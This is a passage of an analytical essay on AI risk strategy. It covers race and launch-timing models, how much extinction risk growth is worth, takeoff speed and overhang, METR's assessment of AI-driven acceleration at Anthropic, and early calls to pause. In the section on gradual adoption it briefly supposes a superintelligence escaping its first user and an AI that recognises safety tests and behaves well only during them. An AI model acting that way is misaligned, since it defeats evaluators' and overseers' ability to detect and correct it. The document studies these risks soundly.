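*Superintelligence 27* also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei, one of which concerns the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of alien civilisations, so something must nearly always stop life from spreading between the stars. This filter may be in our past, if life hardly ever begins. If it is still ahead of us, it is probably not a hostile superintelligence, because that would spread through space and be visible. Other dangers, arriving before AI, would then be worse than they look, and it would be more urgent to build a superintelligence that could protect people from them.

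Readers replied that the known dangers do not seem deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, and that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The argument is a reason to be less certain that background risk is low, but it gives no estimate of that risk, so it cannot show that hurrying is safer.

Amodei also objected to Bostrom's suggestion that computers were already good enough for most of the ways they could help people communicate and deliberate. He argued that people in the 1960s could have thought the same, and would have missed the internet. This is a fair warning against underestimating the benefits of better hardware, but it doesn't reduce the dangers. Bostrom's concern about understanding has held up well, since companies train today's leading AI systems with enormous computing power and only partly understand them.

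## Models of how much risk to accept, 2013 to 2026

Bostrom's book discussed races and delays mostly in words. Around the same time, researchers began to build small mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety. Some predict how developers will behave when each wants to finish first, and others calculate what a single decision-maker should do on everyone's behalf. Most of their inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for finding which guesses matter than for setting an acceptable level of risk.

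### Teams that give up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, or skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

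A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The teams do not care who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, both choose the same safety level, s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so it gains εs. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster also rises by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

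If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/2. A weak team improves its chance of winning by cutting precautions, and it seldom suffers the consequences because it still seldom wins. Stronger teams expect this and cut their precautions too. Even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only ½, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 67%.

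When everyone's capability is public, the important number is the leader's lead, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must lower its own safety, and so its chance of success, to just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

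The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Extra teams usually raise it because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other numbers. With μ = 2, which makes skill more important than cutting corners, the risk for two bitter enemies is 0% with ignorance, 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge.

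More teams can also make the race safer. If μ = 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. This advice seems sound even though the model is very simple. Each team makes only one decision and knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. Real developers who underestimate the danger would take more risk than the model predicts.

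### Races in which firms can respond to each other

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on resources, so each firm must divide what it has between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to end in doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public project help in some circumstances.

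It may be rational for a firm to race towards something with a negative expected value, even though investors facing a large and irreversible loss normally wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe which hits everyone does not affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival do so. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 20% risk of killing everyone, a firm that holds back faces the same 20% risk and also loses the prize. It could still gain from a ban that bound both firms.

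*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy too early if the first mover has an advantage, but may also wait so they can learn for free from their rivals' experiments.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' full speed. While the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

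In the simplest version, the risk is a constant λ per year everywhere beyond the threshold. Two firms that both start at the threshold then face two separate comparisons.

1. If both race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. Both are better off pacing if λ is higher than that.
2. A firm whose rival will race whatever happens gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing down. It slows down alone only if λ is higher than that.

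Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Below a risk of 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, each firm will do what it expects the other to do. Above 10%, permanent racing by both is no longer stable. A risk too low to restrain the firms can still be terrible for everyone else, since 4% a year adds up to a 55% chance of disaster over twenty years. The firms in the model care only about lost profits, so developers who also cared about other people's lives would pace more readily.

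Even when the danger is greater, the leading firm may keep racing if safety research is already far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up years of growth while the danger continued.

Pacing also depends on finding out quickly when a rival cheats. With the same figures, and firms that discount future profits at 25% a year, a risk of 6% a year can sustain pacing only if each firm learns of the other's hidden progress within about 13 months. At 8%, the limit is more than four years. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival's strength only to decide how much to cut back on safety. Firms that can react to each other can also reward a rival's restraint, provided they can observe it.

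In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the danger comes only from developing stronger technology, and that a firm that stops can never restart. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they stop in time to keep the technology below a definite limit. If each thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both continue until disaster is certain. Better monitoring can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

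*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting of the future, danger that falls on others, and the contest between firms. A merger would end the contest, but the merged firm could still be too impatient.

### When a single decision-maker should launch

A decision-maker without rivals still has to choose between the danger of launching and the danger of waiting. Gan credits the basic condition to Binder (2021). Let S(t) be the probability that civilisation survives until year t, h the yearly background risk, and p(t) the probability that a launch in year t goes well. The chance of a good outcome is then S(t) × p(t). Each year of waiting reduces S by a fraction h and raises p by a fraction p′/p, where p′ is the yearly increase in p. Civilisation should therefore wait as long as

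p′/p > h

and launch when the two sides are equal. In other words, it should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard.

This corrects a small mistake in the simpler rule McAleese used, which compares one percentage point of safety progress with one percentage point of background risk. If a launch has a 50% chance of going well, gaining one percentage point a year is a 2% relative improvement, so waiting is worthwhile up to a background risk of 2% a year. The limit is higher than one point because a catastrophe during the wait matters less when the launch would have failed half the time anyway.

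Suppose the launch risk, r, falls each year by a tenth of its current level (k = 0.1) and the background risk, h, is 0.1%. The condition becomes kr/(1 − r) = h, so the best moment to launch is when r = h/(h + k) = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, reaching that level would take thirty years.

People who care mainly about their own survival should also count their chance of dying from ordinary causes. Adding the world's death rate of 0.77% a year brings the acceptable launch risk to 8% and the wait to nine years. A government that fears a nuclear attack would likewise accept more risk than is best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could then make that government willing to launch sooner. In this model, the government would have launched within a few years anyway, so publishing does harm only if others would have used those years to stop it.

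The condition can mislead if progress is uneven. Safety research might stall for ten years and then speed up, and a civilisation that launched during the stall would miss the improvement. Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch adds several stages of progress and the value of longer and better lives.

### How much risk economic growth is worth

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a constant extinction risk, δ. If people value a year of life at v times their yearly consumption, they should continue until

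v = g/δ.

In the United States, v is about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises, because another year of a comfortable life becomes more valuable to them than more money.

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so people should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Well-being today is then 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

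| Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model, if the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off. He also notes that people with low incomes would accept bigger gambles than the rich because they have more to gain from growth.

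In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The first row uses γ = 1.01, which is close to log utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
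|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption barely raises the risk of catastrophe they would accept, because they soon have nearly everything money can give them. A lower death rate raises the acceptable risk greatly, because they can compare the chance of dying in a catastrophe directly with the chance of dying of something else.

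Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks the 10% chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than these figures imply.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people live longer. When Jones reduces discounting to almost nothing, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If the death rate halves, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. His calculation also holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans would only double the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

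Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* supports much more caution than Jones's calculations, mainly because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Accepting a 90% risk might be better than giving up AI's benefits forever and still be a terrible choice if ten years of research could halve the risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and only then apply calculations like his.

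### How much to spend on making AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up almost 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected or at risk. American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

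How much to spend also depends on how far the money can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years, and research could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, even if future generations are given no weight.

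Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, generally because the risk was very small or the research hardly reduced it. When he also counted as many future people as are alive today, the average rose to 18.4%.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed return on safety research. If the extinction risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero. But many AI researchers give estimates far above Jones's 1%. His result strongly supports spending much more to find out whether safety research works, but only weakly supports spending any exact share of GDP.

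### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

In Jones's first model, people are perfectly safe if they never use the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that stagnation is not safe when dangerous technologies already exist. They build on Aschenbrenner (2019), who suggested that the "time of perils" arises because humanity can already destroy itself but is still too poor to want to spend much on safety.

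The economic argument, like Jones's model, starts from the rising value of life. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to another television, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly danger first rises with technology and then falls. Faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous but brings the safe period closer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites evidence that rich countries have been shifting toward safety, including by devoting a rising share of research to health. But even in Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

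Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, described earlier, needs no such change in spending. If δ(A) is the yearly danger at technology level A, the total danger is

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA, and the chance of survival is e^(−X).

Doubling the speed at every level halves X, on the assumption that danger builds up with time and not with progress.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, objected to this assumption by imagining that growth stopped for a thousand years. The model implies that the danger would stay at its present level throughout. The commenter expected it to drop almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Some existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons, would remain, but the commenter is right about the risk from new experiments.

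Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model therefore includes step risk, which they call transition risk. In a passage quoted by *Strategy* (2026), they explain that running dangerous experiments sooner does not change their total risk unless the yearly danger rises proportionally more than the rate of experimentation, in which case each step becomes more dangerous. In the table, the total danger at the present speed is X = 0.4 in every case. "Growing" step risk means that the danger of each step doubles when the speed doubles.

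| Source of the danger | Total risk at half speed | Total risk at present speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state risk | 55% | 33% | 18% |
| Half state risk, half fixed step risk | 45% | 33% | 26% |
| Half state risk, half growing step risk | 39% | 33% | 39% |
| One-eighth state risk, seven-eighths growing step risk | 24% | 33% | 52% |

As long as there is any state risk, the safest speed is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this speed may easily be high, and that below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it applies much less to superintelligence, which is probably closest to the last row. Most of the danger from superintelligence comes from the launch, and a developer in a hurry does less safety work beforehand. Speeding up AI alone also brings the launch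 forward without bringing forward the wealth, institutions and safety research that are supposed to make it less dangerous.

### Going slowly while learning

The planners in the models so far know the size of the risk, or at least its probability. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) instead study how to adopt a powerful technology while society is still learning what harm it does. They find that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is hard to reverse, a result that both of Jones's papers cite.

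For example, suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for twenty years if it is safe. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case full adoption causes permanent damage worth 150.

- Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 165 on average (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 150).
- Waiting a year is worth 171 if people learn the truth in the meantime, and 156 if they learn nothing.
- Using it in a tenth of the economy for a year is worth 170 if that reveals the truth and limits the damage to a tenth.

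Gradual adoption is thus nearly as good as free information, and much better than waiting without learning anything. But it fails if a small trial can do all the damage. If the trial risks the full loss of 150, it is worth only 157, which is worse than adopting at once. A small trial would limit the harm from fraud, job losses and faulty medical advice fairly well. A superintelligence that could escape from its first user could do all the damage in a small trial, so people would have to learn from weaker systems instead.

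Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study regulators who do not know how people will learn about a technology's dangers. According to Gan, their 2026 paper shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that changes as evidence comes in. Developers can still slow down further after bad news, but they cannot race ahead on weak good news, because the limit holds until the regulator has seen enough to raise it.

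A worst-case rule suits a problem in which nobody trusts the probabilities, but here it depends on the regulator having reliable evidence. If an AI can recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, reassuring results would raise the limit just when it should fall. Gan's own model addresses the separate problem of whether a cap on risk and a cap on delay can both be kept.

### Inputs that reverse the answers

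Small changes in a few inputs can turn "go faster" into "wait". In Jones's first model, using the AI is never worthwhile if the extinction risk is above about 1.7% a year (10% growth divided by 6), and nobody can yet tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%. In Binder's model, if a launch has an 80% chance of going well and that chance rises by one percentage point a year, the launch should wait unless the background risk is above 1.25% a year. The other facts that matter most are whether AI would greatly extend people's lives, whether hurrying makes each new step more dangerous, and whether a rival would slow down too. Two inputs are largely matters of value: how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty, and how much future generations count.

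Differences between forecasts can reverse a model's answer even when the values in it stay the same. Clancy asked whether faster science is worth the risk of engineered pandemics, using forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants. About half were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of the model favours not speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that to get the same result with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

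## Whether starting sooner makes takeoff slower, 2018 to 2026

The models of acceptable risk leave out the overhang, and including it could change their results. If a late start makes takeoff faster, developers may be safer starting early. Testing that claim requires a definition of slow takeoff, and Paul Christiano's is widely used.

### Christiano's definition and Yudkowsky's objections

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years, which means even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the biggest boom in history. His definition measures effects on the economy, so a takeoff could count as slow even if AI went from human level to superintelligence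 within months.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone would probably build a slightly worse but already very useful AI before anyone built one that could transform the world. In his view, a slow takeoff therefore means that AI has larger effects earlier, with weaker systems changing the economy for years before superintelligence becomes possible.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay online in September 2021. Yudkowsky objected that the date when superintelligence becomes possible is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so in 2021 they were predicting large effects later than he was. Christiano was comparing takeoffs that end on the same date, while Yudkowsky was comparing what the two camps believed.

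Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans, but far less than a tenth of the impact humans have on the world. He thought regulation would hold back weaker AI as well, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes years. He expected output to grow by about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

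Christiano preferred to ask when AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive, after allowing for every bottleneck. He thought AI would improve smoothly and overtake human researchers when it was progressing about as fast as they were, so its impact would double in about a year rather than in weeks. But he also suggested that once AI had doubled the pace of research, the next doubling might take only six months and the one after that three. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, all of them together would take twelve months, so even the gradual view allowed for a very short last stage.

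### The argument from overhang

Christiano thought sudden jumps were most likely in areas where people had spent little money. He pointed to the game of Go, where progress jumped after DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thought an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars would have fewer easy improvements left. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

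Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a similar idea to defend building AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought short timelines would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff by leaving a smaller overhang in computing power. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

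The part about overhang has five steps:

1. More computing power makes AI more capable, even with the same methods.
2. Chips keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is building advanced AI.
3. Developers who start later can therefore use more computing power as soon as they have a working method, and their AI improves faster.
4. A faster takeoff is more dangerous, because people have less time to notice mistakes and correct them.
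5. Starting early is therefore safer, provided that the slower takeoff is worth more than the years of preparation it costs.

Altman's short statement omits the condition in the last step. The benefit of starting early depends on the size of the overhang. The table shows what would build up if developers stopped training stronger AI for five years, using Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth rates (1.5 times for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for methods).

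| What keeps growing during the halt | Growth over five years | Normal progress waiting at the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 7.6 times | 11 months |
| Hardware and spending on it | About 740 times | 2 years 10 months |
| Hardware, spending and methods | About 100,000 times | 5 years |

If only hardware improves, a five-year halt delays AI by about four years, although the eleven months of stored progress might arrive quickly afterwards. The overhang is much larger if companies keep buying chips at the usual rate, perhaps to run existing AI for their customers. In the last row, the halt might cause almost no delay. The second step of the argument is therefore right, but the jump it predicts is modest unless most of the industry's growth continues during a halt. Hardware might also improve more slowly during a halt, since AI companies are among the chip industry's biggest customers.

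### Objections to starting early

Companies that start early also expand the supply of computing power. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. At the growth rates given above, spending adds more computing power each year than better hardware does, and much of that spending would not have happened without the success of earlier AI products. A developer who wanted computing power to be scarce during takeoff would be unlikely to expand the supply beforehand.

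Altman's defenders can answer that computing power already in use is not an overhang, so nobody can suddenly add it to a training run. But companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and once AI can do research, they could use those chips to run thousands of AI researchers instead. A bigger industry would have more chips to switch to this use.

Early investment also speeds up later research. Successful products attract money, staff and rivals, and they provide tools for building the next generation. If an early start brings human-level AI forward by five years and stretches takeoff from twelve months to eighteen, safety researchers lose five years before takeoff and gain six months during it. Starting early is then worthwhile only if a month of safety work during takeoff achieves more than ten months of it beforehand.

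Time late in development might be worth that much, since researchers could then test safety methods on the system that will need them. But if late time is worth more than early time, the obvious policy is to slow down late, which gains the valuable months without giving up the earlier years. Hurrying first makes sense only for someone who thinks that a deliberate slowdown will be impossible, or that a head start will make one possible. Altman's overhang argument doesn't show that either is true.

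Christiano identified another kind of overhang in the 2021 exchange. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later changed their minds. By then the research tools would be far stronger than the ones people had learned to manage. This is a good argument against a ban on AI-assisted research that lets everything else keep growing and later collapses. It is a weaker argument against a slowdown that also limits computing power and is lifted in small steps.

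### Models of takeoff speed, 2023 to 2025

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of a gradual takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. In his model, the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the second point requires than the first, and how quickly developers can add it. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI doubles the pace of progress halfway through, takeoff lasts three years. Davidson put the chance of takeoff lasting less than three years at about 50%, and less than one year at about 25%.

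Davidson also found that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff makes that AI arrive sooner. When the gap between the two points is wide, useful AI comes early and speeds up the rest of the research. This supports Christiano's claim about earlier effects. It also gives a reason, unrelated to overhang, for short timelines and slow takeoffs to go together. If Davidson was right, seeing the two together would not show that an early start caused the slow takeoff.

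Davidson's later work at Forethought dealt with an explosion driven by better software, with no increase in computing power. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, focuses on the return on research, r. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. If AI does all the research, better software supplies more research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

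| Return on research, r | Second doubling | Thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 months | About 9 years |
| 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 1.4 months | 7 months |

In a second Forethought paper from 2025, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for r, with a wide range on either side. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

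The AI Futures Project's current model, which produced the year-and-a-half estimate given earlier, separates coding from "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, AI automates coding first. The speed of takeoff then depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Limited computing power also restricts how many experiments anyone can run.

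In the last two models, takeoff can be fast even if developers start early and leave no chips unused, because the acceleration comes from AI improving its own software. A large stock of chips would still make takeoff faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks that autumn examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

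The main published evidence is an index of scores on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The figure may be lower with those models included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

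The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. Signs of acceleration also appeared before this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

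METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

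Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it when three conditions hold: it observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in a single year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

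On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about a single model.

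The threshold may have been crossed months before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

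Anthropic also admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. That weakens the fourth step of the overhang argument, which assumes that people will use the time a slower takeoff gives them. If a doubling takes a year but the developer recognises it only after nine months, only three months remain to respond.

### What a doubling implies about takeoff

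Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better software. If compute grows at its old rate, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
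2. Software research needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, so the requirement keeps rising. After several months it may be about tenfold.

With the growth rates used earlier, the first step would require software to improve 3.2 times as fast, a little above Cotra's range. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, made a more cautious estimate, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, this implies that AI made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

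Cotra's third step matters most for takeoff. If a doubled pace lasts, AI must be helping more and more, because the requirement keeps rising. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year, much like Christiano's series of six months, three months and so on. Mowshowitz also thinks that, on such an extrapolation, AI that fully automates its own improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

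One doubling does not show that the next will be faster. AI could double the pace of research by taking over the parts with clear answers, then stall on choosing what to investigate or on waiting for experiments. METR measured well-specified tasks, which are least likely to reveal such a stall. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes full self-improvement as neither achieved nor inevitable. The evidence makes a takeoff lasting decades look much less likely, but it does not yet show whether takeoff would last several months or several years.

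The findings are also evidence against Altman's conclusion that an early start would keep takeoff slow. Developers did start early, with heavy investment and years of public use, yet the pace at a leading company has roughly doubled. A later start could still have been worse, and nobody can check, because developers didn't wait. But if METR is right about the causes, the present acceleration comes mainly from AI's contribution to research, which early investment helped to create, and unused chips are at most a secondary cause.

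There may still be an overhang of methods. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. If so, a leak could let its rivals advance quickly without new chips.

Takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's test. AI improved gradually, as he predicted, from poor coding assistants to systems that do much of a leading company's programming. But world output is not growing nearly fast enough to double in four years. If research keeps accelerating as Cotra extrapolates, superintelligence will arrive before the economy completes such a doubling.

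## Calls to pause and calls to accelerate, 2022 to 2026

Until the end of 2022, hardly anyone who feared superintelligence campaigned to slow it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this odd. People worried about extinction had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed as too ambitious the idea of persuading others not to build a bad one. Grace's examples of slowing down included cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers to less dangerous work, and halting some kinds of work until people could be confident of their safety.

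As evidence that this is possible, Grace lists valuable technologies that people have already held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans, and as far as she knew, this restraint had not required an explicit agreement between countries. The list is a good answer to Vinge's claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But it also supports the case against holding technologies back, because if a vaccine would have worked, the ban on trials probably led to a great many deaths.

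### From a six-month pause to a ban

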